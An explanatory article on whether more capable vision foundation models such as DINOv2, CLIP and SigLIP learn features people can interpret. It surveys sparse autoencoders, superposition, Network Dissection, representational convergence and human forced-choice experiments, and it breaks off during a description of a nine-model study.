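# Human interpretability of vision foundation models: does a more capable model learn features that people can understand?

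## Capability and interpretability: what each word means for a vision model

A vision foundation model is an image model pretrained on a very large collection of pictures so that other people can reuse it for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 from Meta, CLIP from OpenAI and SigLIP from Google DeepMind are among the best known. Engineers use them to sort photographs, outline objects, track things through video and guide robots, and some have started to try them in clinical decision support and self-driving cars.

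Developers usually judge vision models by how well they perform. Whether people can understand what a model has learned is a separate question that requires experiments with human participants. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on six models and concludes that a model's performance is a poor predictor of how well people can understand it. To check this claim, a reader needs to know how these networks work internally, what "capability" measures, and what the participants were trying to understand.

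### From a picture to activations

All six models are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image makes 196 patches when P is 16 and 256 patches when P is 14. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size of the model, and the network adds to it a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch, and by the end of the network it serves as a summary of the whole image.

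The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base size. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for a patch of fur can take in information from a patch that shows an ear. A small network then processes each vector separately. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. In the basic design, a Base model with 16-pixel patches ends with 197 vectors, 196 for the patches and one for the class token, each containing 768 numbers.

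### What the training rewards

The architecture leaves open what those numbers will represent. Training settles that, and it is where the model families part ways.

A supervised model learns to predict the labels people have given to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a classifier to the class token and trained the whole network on labelled sets. These included ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its larger version with 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

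Self-supervised models get no labels and no captions. For DINOv2, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" network. The two receive different crops of the same image, and each produces a probability distribution over a large set of learned categories. The loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

is small when the student's distribution $p_s$ matches the teacher's $p_t$. A second task hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions. The teacher is just a running average of the student's own past weights, so it brings in no outside knowledge. Human choices do get in through the data, though: the 142 million training images are largely ones that an automatic search picked for their resemblance to existing curated collections, ImageNet among them.

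Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled this recipe up to roughly 1.7 billion curated images and a network of 6.7 billion weights. As training went on, the patch vectors became less local, and a patch would come to resemble irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image. To fix this, they introduced Gram anchoring, which penalizes the network when the similarities between pairs of patches in an image differ from those produced by an earlier version of the network, whose patch vectors were more local. The vectors can change as long as their similarities to each other stay the same. The smaller DINOv3 models, including the Base one, learned by imitating the large network (a process called distillation). The developers did not apply Gram anchoring in that step, so any benefit the smaller models got from it came through the large network.

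CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns each image into a vector and another does the same for each text. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the N true ones while lowering that of the rest. In effect, the model is trained to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. CLIP's batch size was 32,768, which gives more than a billion pairings per batch.

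SigLIP drops this competition. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a loss that works on each pair alone. As *BiCLIP* (2026) lays it out, image vector $\mathbf{i}_j$ and text vector $\mathbf{t}_k$ get a score

$$s_{j,k} = e^{\tau}\,(\mathbf{i}_j \cdot \mathbf{t}_k) + b,$$

with τ and b learned, and training treats that score as the answer to a yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? Experiments on the interpretability of CLIP and SigLIP as vision models examine the image half and leave the text half aside.

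### Capability

Capability here means how well a model performs on benchmark tasks. To compare models built for different tasks, researchers commonly use a linear probe. They freeze the model's weights and train a single linear layer on top of its activations. For ImageNet, the layer takes the class token and computes one score for each of the 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class gets the highest score. Since a linear layer can only weight its inputs and add them up, a good result means that the frozen activations already held the information in a form simple enough for a linear layer to use. It doesn't show whether a person could understand that information.

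ADE20K is a finer test, in which the model assigns each pixel to one of 150 categories. It has about 20,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. The linear layer now works on the patch vectors. The score for each category is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labels assign to that category, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Suppose a road covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as road, 60 of them correctly. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120, or 50%. The average over all categories is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU.

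Models that score about the same on one of these benchmarks can score very differently on the other. Siméoni and colleagues tested Base-size models on ImageNet with a cleaned-up set of labels, and DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (the successor to SigLIP) tied at 89.3%, with DINOv2 at 89.0%. On ADE20K, DINOv3 scored 51.8, DINOv2 48.4 and SigLIP 2 41.6. As the largest DINOv3 model trained, its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation performance on another dataset fell after about 200,000 steps. "More capable" therefore has no single meaning, and a claim that capability does or doesn't predict something has to specify the benchmark.

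### Neurons, features and superposition

The simplest unit to study inside a network is a neuron, a single coordinate of a layer's activations. A Base model has 768 neurons in each layer's output. If neuron 212 had a high value on every patch with a dog's ear and a value near zero on all others, a researcher could call it a detector for dogs' ears.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things a person would consider unrelated, such as ears and bicycle spokes. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If the network gives each visual pattern its own nearly perpendicular direction, the patterns will interfere slightly, and any one neuron will take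 part in many of them.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Finding such neurons therefore doesn't prove that superposition caused them.

If patterns do lie along directions, then people should try to interpret directions. In this field, a "feature" is a direction in a layer's activations that is meant to represent one visual pattern. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also have a causal role in what the model does, which researchers can test by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching the output. The term "unit" covers both neurons and features, and experimenters have tested people on both.

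### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. The usual way to get one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the TopK version, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z.$$

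Here h is the activation vector for one patch. The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each kept score by that feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{out}}$) and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrices to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to h as possible.

In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features, each a direction of length 1: *beak* is (1, 0), *grass* is (0, 1) and *wheel* is (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions with no bias, and K = 1.

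| Activation h | Scores: beak, grass, wheel | Feature kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 5 | wheel | (4, 3) |
| (4, 0) | 4, 0, 3.2 | beak | (4, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 4.8 | wheel | (3.84, 2.88) |

The first neuron has the value 4 in both of the first two rows, so someone who watched only that neuron would conclude that it responds equally to wheels and beaks. The dictionary separates the two. The third row shows a drawback of allowing only one feature. The reconstruction is a distance of 1.4 from the true vector, and the analysis leaves out that remainder.

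Real dictionaries are much bigger. Colin and colleagues used K = 38 and ten times as many features as neurons, or 7,680 features for a Base model, and trained on patch activations from ImageNet's training images. Their reconstructions accounted for 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, depending on the model. Barez and colleagues list other known problems with SAEs, including features that never activate, near-duplicates, and dictionaries that change when training is repeated from another random start.

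The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. It doesn't measure whether people can understand those parts, though researchers hope they will. Researchers often call SAE features "monosemantic" (having one meaning), but whether this is true of a particular feature has to be tested.

### What the participants get to see

Participants in an experiment can't interpret a direction in a 768-dimensional space, so researchers represent it with pictures. Colin and colleagues showed three kinds of pictures side by side.

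Top-activating images are the natural photographs on which the feature has its highest values; participants saw nine of them. They are easy to understand and can correct a hasty guess about what the feature represents. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. When they looked for its counterpart in DINOv2, they found a feature that responded to the Brazilian pictures but whose top-activating ImageNet images were lamps.

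A synthetic feature visualization is an artificial image that an algorithm adjusts step by step to maximize the feature's activation, under constraints that keep the image from turning into noise. In principle, this isolates what drives the feature from whatever else happens to appear in photographs. The images tend to be strange, though, and the instructions for participants in the six-model study included a warning about this.

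Heatmaps show where in an image a feature responds. The method in that study, RISE, repeatedly covers random parts of an image, records how the feature's activation changes, and colours each region by how much it seems to matter. Without a heatmap, a person looking at nine photographs of turtles can't tell whether the feature stands for the shell, the eye or the wet sand.

### What counts as understanding

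Human interpretability is how well people, shown an explanation of part of a model, can predict or describe what that part responds to. Colin and colleagues test both abilities. Participants either click on the spot in a new image where they think a feature is active, or write a short description of the feature. This definition requires that a person can be wrong. If a researcher looks at nine pictures and guesses that a feature responds to wheels, the guess is evidence of interpretability only once it succeeds on a picture the researcher hadn't seen.

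People use the word "interpretable" for several related properties. One is faithfulness, which is a property of the explanation. A heatmap is faithful if it marks the regions that drive the feature. Barez and colleagues note that different heatmap methods can give substantially different answers for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights. This is a problem for the clicking task, because the experimenters have to score each click against a heatmap. A participant could learn to predict an unfaithful heatmap perfectly without understanding anything about the model. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmap is only a proxy for the regions that drive the feature, and they rescored the clicks with a second method as a check.

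A model can be open without being interpretable. Anyone can download the code and weights of CLIP and DINOv2, which makes interpretability experiments possible, but nobody can learn what a Base-size model responds to by reading through its 86 million weights.

A participant's confidence is also a poor substitute, since people can be sure of a wrong description. The six-model study therefore recorded confidence separately from accuracy.

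The last is human-like behaviour. A model might rely on the same regions of a picture that people attend to, or its measure of which images are similar might match people's judgments (researchers call this representational alignment). Both compare the model with people, but neither measures whether people can understand the model. A network's similarity scores could match people's for every pair of images even if nobody could make sense of its features. Human-likeness and interpretability are therefore different quantities, though human-like models may turn out to be easier to understand.

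Two classifiers could each recognize a species of woodpecker with 90% accuracy but rely on different features. One might use a feature that is active on the red patch on the bird's head, and the other a blend of feather texture, bark and soft light spread over half the picture. Participants shown the first feature would click on the head of a new bird and write "red patch on head". For the second, the heatmaps would cover most of the bird and some of the tree, participants' clicks would be no more accurate than chance, and their descriptions would range from "feathers" to "forest" to "blurry". By the definition, the first feature is interpretable and the second isn't, even though the classifiers are equally accurate.

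The diffuse pattern could still be a coherent piece of information; Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for concepts that have no natural human description. It could even be the better feature, because in some woodpecker species only the males have the red patch, and a classifier that relies on the patch would fail on the females. Some participants might also learn to click in the right places without having a word for the pattern. They could then predict the feature but not describe it, and a single yes or no would hide that. The result also depends on who takes part. An ornithologist might immediately name a pattern that forty other participants could not, so a score for human interpretability always applies to a particular combination of feature, explanation and group of people.

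## Why a more capable model might be easier, or harder, to understand

Researchers have given several reasons to expect more capable vision models to be easier to understand, and several to expect them to be harder. Most of these arguments are weakest at the last step, the inference from a fact about the model to how well people can understand it.

### Early evidence for optimism: Network Dissection

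In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared convolutional networks, the dominant design in vision before transformers. A unit in such a network is a channel, which produces a map with one activation for each location in the image. They built Broden to test whether a unit matched something people have a word for. Broden is a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from scenes and objects to textures and colours, and most of the labels mark individual pixels.

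The method treats each unit as a segmentation model. It takes the locations where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% across the whole collection and measures their overlap with the labelled region for each concept, using intersection over union. If the highest score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. The 0.04 cut-off is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of the networks was stable under other cut-offs.

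ResNet ranked as the most interpretable network, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which is also roughly their order of accuracy on ImageNet. Simple classifiers trained on each network's activations to recognize human actions also tended to do better when the network had more object detectors. So in 2017 it looked as if more capable networks might also be more interpretable.

But the counts come from layers of very different sizes. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048, so ResNet had eight times as many units that could match a concept. The score also depends on which concepts Broden lists, because a unit that responds to a pattern anyone would recognize isn't counted if Broden leaves that pattern out. Colin and colleagues also object that the method treats matching a listed concept as the same thing as being understandable. If more capable models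 learn finer distinctions than the list contains, Network Dissection will undercount those distinctions.

Some of the paper's own experiments also give reason to doubt that more capable models are easier to understand. Adding batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training) to AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still make the same predictions, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Two equally capable networks can therefore score very differently on the interpretability of their neurons.

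### Do human-like errors mean human-like features?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine models on people and found that scale did not make them easier to understand. They gave two reasons to expect that it would. One is that models trained on more data make errors more like people's because they rely on features more like people's, which people should find easier to understand.

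The evidence on errors comes from Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They showed 90 people distorted pictures for a fifth of a second each, asked them to choose among 16 categories, and gave the same pictures to 52 models. Their measure, error consistency, is the agreement between a person and a model beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

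$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

Here o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If o is 84%, the consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Training on more data often made models' errors more consistent with people's, but only in some conditions. On five of the 17 datasets, including sketches and silhouettes, the models that were more accurate on the distorted images also made more human-like errors. On the other 12, a large gap remained, and greater accuracy did not narrow it. More data is also not enough by itself. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was very accurate on distorted images but had poor error consistency with people, while CLIP, trained on 400 million, came much closer.

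It is less certain that models with human-like errors also use human-like features. Error consistency records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so a person who takes a sketched dog for a cat and a model that takes it for a chair count as agreeing. Some pictures are also so degraded that almost any observer would get them wrong, whatever features it used. More direct comparisons are less encouraging. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found that the most accurate of 84 networks had become less like people in which parts of a picture they relied on.

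Even if a model used human-like features, people might not be able to understand those features when they see them one at a time. Most people can recognize a friend's face without being able to say what they recognize it by. The rotation experiment also shows that a layer can hold familiar information even when each of its neurons mixes many features.

### More room for features

The other reason Zimmermann and colleagues gave is that a larger network could spread its features over more neurons. If superposition is what makes single neurons hard to interpret, each neuron would then become easier to understand.

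*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this kind of crowding in small artificial networks but left open how well those networks represent real ones. Mixed neurons can also arise without crowding. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes how a network's random starting weights can make a constant fraction of its features share neurons, however many neurons it has, so adding more wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

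According to the same survey, toy networks give the most important features their own dimensions, make less important ones share, and may leave out the least useful. A wider network could therefore use its new dimensions to represent features it had previously ignored. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, below a critical width, the toy model represents only some of the features, and widening it brings in more of them. Above that width, it represents them all, and its error falls in inverse proportion to width. Whether widening a real vision model reduces the sharing of dimensions would depend on which side of the critical width it is on, and nobody knows how many features there are to represent.

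The evidence from large models comes from language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the error of open-weight language models was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the power of 1 that the toy model predicts under strong superposition. If strong superposition explains this result, even large models still represent more features than they have dimensions. According to the review, the supporting measurements covered only the part of the network that outputs words, and don't identify what drives the error elsewhere.

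Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768 units, and simplified the layers after it. Many more concept detectors appeared, but widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few new concepts. This gives some support to the idea that having room for more features helps. However, the wider network was half a percentage point less accurate than the original, so the gain came from the added width or the simplified layers, not from greater capability.

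The four foundation models in the six-model study are no wider than the larger of the supervised models that Colin and colleagues compared them with. If a foundation model has learned more patterns than that supervised model but has the same 768 dimensions to represent them, the argument from room implies that its neurons will be harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the crowded patterns, so to the extent that it works, extra room should make little difference to the features it finds.

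### Do capable models converge?

A more ambitious argument starts from the premise that models and people share the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, they converge on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

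"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why more capable models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further. The brain has much the same problem of extracting structure from images, so it might arrive at a similar representation. Concluding that these models are easier to interpret requires a further assumption, that people can understand a representation because it resembles their own.

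To measure the similarity between two models, the researchers find the 10 images that each model places closest to a given image, and count how many appear on both lists. They repeat this for every image. Huh and colleagues report that when they compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions, agreement rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours among the 1,024 picture-caption pairs in the comparison, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours still differ.

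In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give higher scores to wider models, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, are more likely to get a high score by chance.

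To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the whole comparison many times. Any similarity that survives shuffling is due to chance. They took τ, the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, as the new zero, and rescaled the observed score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw similarity of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 thus shrinks to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between language-model capability and one standard global measure of similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend with model size disappeared. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart items are or in the overall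 structure of the space. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as refining the Platonic one, since full convergence would imply shared neighbours but not the other way round.

Even if models agree with each other, they may not be capturing a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that models could also agree because they have picked up the same spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that developers often try to imitate human performance, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

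For interpretability there is a more basic gap. These measures depend only on similarities between images, and rotating a representation leaves every similarity unchanged, because

$$\langle Qf(x),\, Qf(y)\rangle = \langle f(x),\, f(y)\rangle$$

for any rotation Q. A network and its rotated copy would therefore count as perfectly converged, though in the AlexNet experiment the copy had 80% fewer interpretable units. The objection has less force against features from a sparse autoencoder, which can look for directions wherever they lie. But even there, similarity scores don't determine which directions the autoencoder will choose or whether people can recognize them.

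### The case that capability has a cost

The belief that more accurate models are harder to understand predates vision foundation models. It seems to follow from comparing simple models with deep networks. A deep network with millions of weights is more accurate on many problems than a short decision tree or a linear regression with five coefficients, but it is also much harder for people to follow.

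In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand. She argued that simple rules often do about as well as complicated models on data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age and criminal record. She also argued that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. For images, she pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training pictures.

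Rudin's argument is about models designed to be interpretable. If she is right, a more capable model doesn't have to be less interpretable, but that is no reason to expect DINOv2 or CLIP, which weren't designed that way, to be easy to understand. A trade-off could still exist in practice because developers optimize only for benchmarks. Fel and colleagues studied a similar case. As networks had become more accurate, their strategies had become less like people's, but when the researchers added a penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do, the retrained networks became both more accurate and more humanlike.

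A newer version of the pessimistic argument is about models that outperform people. Colin and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation of their results, that foundation models match or exceed human performance partly by using "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. The argument is that a model that outperforms people must be doing something they don't, and that this will be unfamiliar to them.

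A model can outperform people without using unfamiliar features. It may apply familiar ones more consistently, or have seen far more examples. A network that names dog breeds better than most people could be relying on ear shape and coat length, which any breeder would recognize. People can also learn unfamiliar features. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what individual neurons respond to, has said that he learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by inspecting ImageNet models.

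### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured that optimists and pessimists about whether people can understand more capable models are each right over part of the capability range. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long exchanges with Olah, who confirmed in the comments that the account was "pretty accurate".

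The curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. It then falls because, according to Olah, mid-sized models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, and interpretability rises until about human-level performance. After that it falls again, as models use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. Olah expects this last decline to be gradual, with abstractions that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to understand.

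*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* supports the rising stretch of the curve with Olah's experience that more powerful models tend to have clearer concepts. Its one example is that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet. Network Dissection ranks the two the same way, but two networks, from 2012 and 2014, can't establish a curve. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, called the evidence weak in a comment on Hubinger's post. He also pointed out that the concepts a system uses can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

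It is also unclear where today's vision models fall on the curve. Geirhos and colleagues found that by 2021 the best models already matched or beat people on most of their distorted pictures, at least when people got only a brief look. If "human-level" means recognizing objects, current models could be past the peak and getting harder to understand. But if it means general intelligence, image models are still far below the peak and should be getting easier to understand. Unless researchers decide in advance what the horizontal axis measures, almost any result could fit the curve.

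### Four claims to keep apart

People who argue about capability and interpretability may be defending any of four different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not count against another.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Capability guarantees interpretability | One model that is more capable than another and that people understand less well |
| Capability tends to raise interpretability | A large, varied set of models in which the correlation is near zero or negative |
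| Capability and interpretability are unrelated | A clear pattern in a large set of models, whether it rises, falls or bends |
| Capability costs interpretability | As a tendency: a correlation near zero or above it in a large set. As a necessity: one way to make a model more understandable without making it less capable |

The claim that a more capable model is guaranteed to be easier to understand is the easiest to refute. AlexNet with batch normalization is already a counterexample if interpretability is measured by Broden's concepts, though a weak one, because the gain in accuracy is only half a point. Counterexamples from experiments on people are stronger, provided that the difference in scores is larger than the noise. The claim that a more capable model must be harder to understand, which Rudin denied, is about as easy to refute, because a single model that is more capable and no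 harder to understand would disprove it. Single cases like these have little bearing on the claims about tendencies.

The claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated needs the most data to support it. Colin and colleagues defend a version of this claim, writing that the relationship is "neither a tradeoff nor a free lunch". A correlation that isn't statistically significant is weak support, because few correlations are significant in a small sample. If researchers measured a correlation of exactly zero across six models, the usual 95% interval for the true value would run from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the true relationship could still be strong in either direction. With 100 models, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.2. These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but many share training data or a training recipe.

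Interpretability and capability can also be closely related even if their correlation is zero. If interpretability rises up to some level of capability and then falls, as on the upper part of Olah's curve, a sample that covers both sides of the peak could show no overall trend. Checking for this requires plotting the points.

Comparing finished models is a poor way to find out whether greater capability causes a model to be easier or harder to interpret. CLIP and a supervised transformer, for example, differ in their data and objective as well as their capability. A better test would train a single architecture on increasing amounts of the same kind of data and ask people to interpret the resulting model at each stage.

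## Choosing between two images: the forced-choice test and the nine-model comparison

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the optimistic arguments with human participants in a 2023 study of nine models. In their forced-choice test, a person picks which of two new images activates a unit more, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Some of the same researchers had developed the test a few years earlier on a single network, where its strengths and weaknesses are easiest to see.

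### One trial

The participant sees 20 photographs on one screen. Eighteen are reference images: the nine on the right strongly activate a certain unit, and the nine on the left activate it least. The two in the middle are new and are called query images. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to say which one activates it strongly.

Suppose the photographs on the right show a honeycomb, a wire fence and several football nets, and the ones on the left show lakes and bare walls. The two new pictures are a tennis racket and a sand dune. Most people would choose the racket, whether they thought the unit responded to nets, hexagons or just fine detail. A correct answer therefore shows that a participant has learned something about the unit, but not how precisely they understand it.

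The researchers run a large set of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly each one activates the unit. For a channel in a convolutional network, they average the activations over all locations to get one number per photograph. The reference and query images both come from the two ends of this ranking.

A unit's interpretability score is the share of trials that people get right, and a model's score is the average over its units. These scores look more impressive than they are, because half of all guesses are right. If participants fully understood a fraction u of the units and guessed on the rest, their score would be

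$$s = u + \frac{1-u}{2},$$

so a score of 80% would mean that they understood 60% of the units. Real understanding is more a matter of degree, but the formula gives a feel for the scale.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

The test began as a way to check whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what a unit inside the network will do. Many researchers relied on these artificial images, but nobody had measured whether they help. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used GoogLeNet to compare the visualizations with ordinary photographs, included only as a simple baseline.

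In the first experiment, ten participants familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. Without reference images they were correct close to 50% of the time, so participants couldn't work out the answer from the query images alone.

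A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, compared experts with non-experts and varied the reference images. The 13 non-experts did about as well as the ten experts, which made it reasonable to move later studies to cheap online platforms. The number and kind of reference images mattered more. Participants got 73% right with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. For synthetic images, the same change raised the score only from 64% to 72%. Chris Olah and his co-workers had singled out some of GoogLeNet's channels as especially easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues tested whether these were representative of the rest. People did slightly better on them than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant.

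A high score might not mean that participants understood the channel. After the experiments, three participants stressed how much the weakly activating images had helped them decide. This suggests that people can sometimes answer by ruling out the wrong image, a problem that Colin and colleagues later measured. Borowski and colleagues also looked through the trials channel by channel and were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and they could not say how.

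They wanted to find the most that anyone could learn from these images, so they also made the task as easy as they could by taking the query images from the extreme ends of the ranking. They warned that the results might not carry over to less extreme query images.

### Covering part of the picture

If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will be full of dogs' faces, and someone who wrongly concludes that it responds to faces will still pass the test. Supporters of synthetic images argued that those images should help in exactly this kind of case.

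In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues changed the task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in the same network and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90 × 90 pixel square of uniform colour. They placed the square where it left the unit's activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which required knowing which part of the photograph the unit responded to.

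The researchers tried five kinds of reference images, with 50 online participants for each. They also took the test themselves to see how well people could do if they understood the task perfectly and were certainly trying.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
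| Photographs with everything blurred except one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images had no advantage over photographs, and none of the reference images helped much. People scored 60% without any. A simple rule that uses no information about the unit, choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, scored 63%.

Some of the drop from about 90% to 67% comes from the new task. The two copies are the same photograph, so they can activate the unit almost equally, and people did tend to do better when the difference in activation was larger. The fixed square may also cover only part of what the unit responds to. But even allowing for these problems, people often couldn't tell what in a photograph a unit responded to, although they could tell the photographs that activated it most from those that activated it least.

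### Nine models, 84 units each

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the original task and applied it to nine models. They chose the models so that pairs or groups would differ mainly in one respect.

| What varies | Models |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) |
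| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, with about 1 million ImageNet images, against CLIP versions of both, with 400 million images |
| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image |

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, and drawing from all units at once would have mostly sampled those layers. For the transformers, they used neurons from the small network that processes each position separately.

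The researchers calculated the number of units, 84 per model, in advance. In a pilot study on themselves and their lab colleagues, they found a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They judged that a difference of this size would matter in practice and calculated that detecting it reliably would take at least 86 units per model. They also wanted 30 answers per unit and thought one person could do about 40 real trials without losing focus. With 84 units the numbers divide evenly, since 63 people doing 40 trials each give 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit.

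With a standard deviation of 15 points across units, the average over 84 units has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, and the difference between two models has a margin of about 4.5 points. The experiment could therefore detect a big gap between two models but could easily miss a small one.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do short tasks for pay. Only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99% could join, and they first had to solve a set of practice trials. The researchers hid five very easy trials among the real ones to check that participants were paying attention. They excluded anyone who got more than one of these wrong, read the instructions in under 15 seconds, rushed or took far too long, or chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed these checks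 for each model and each type of reference image.

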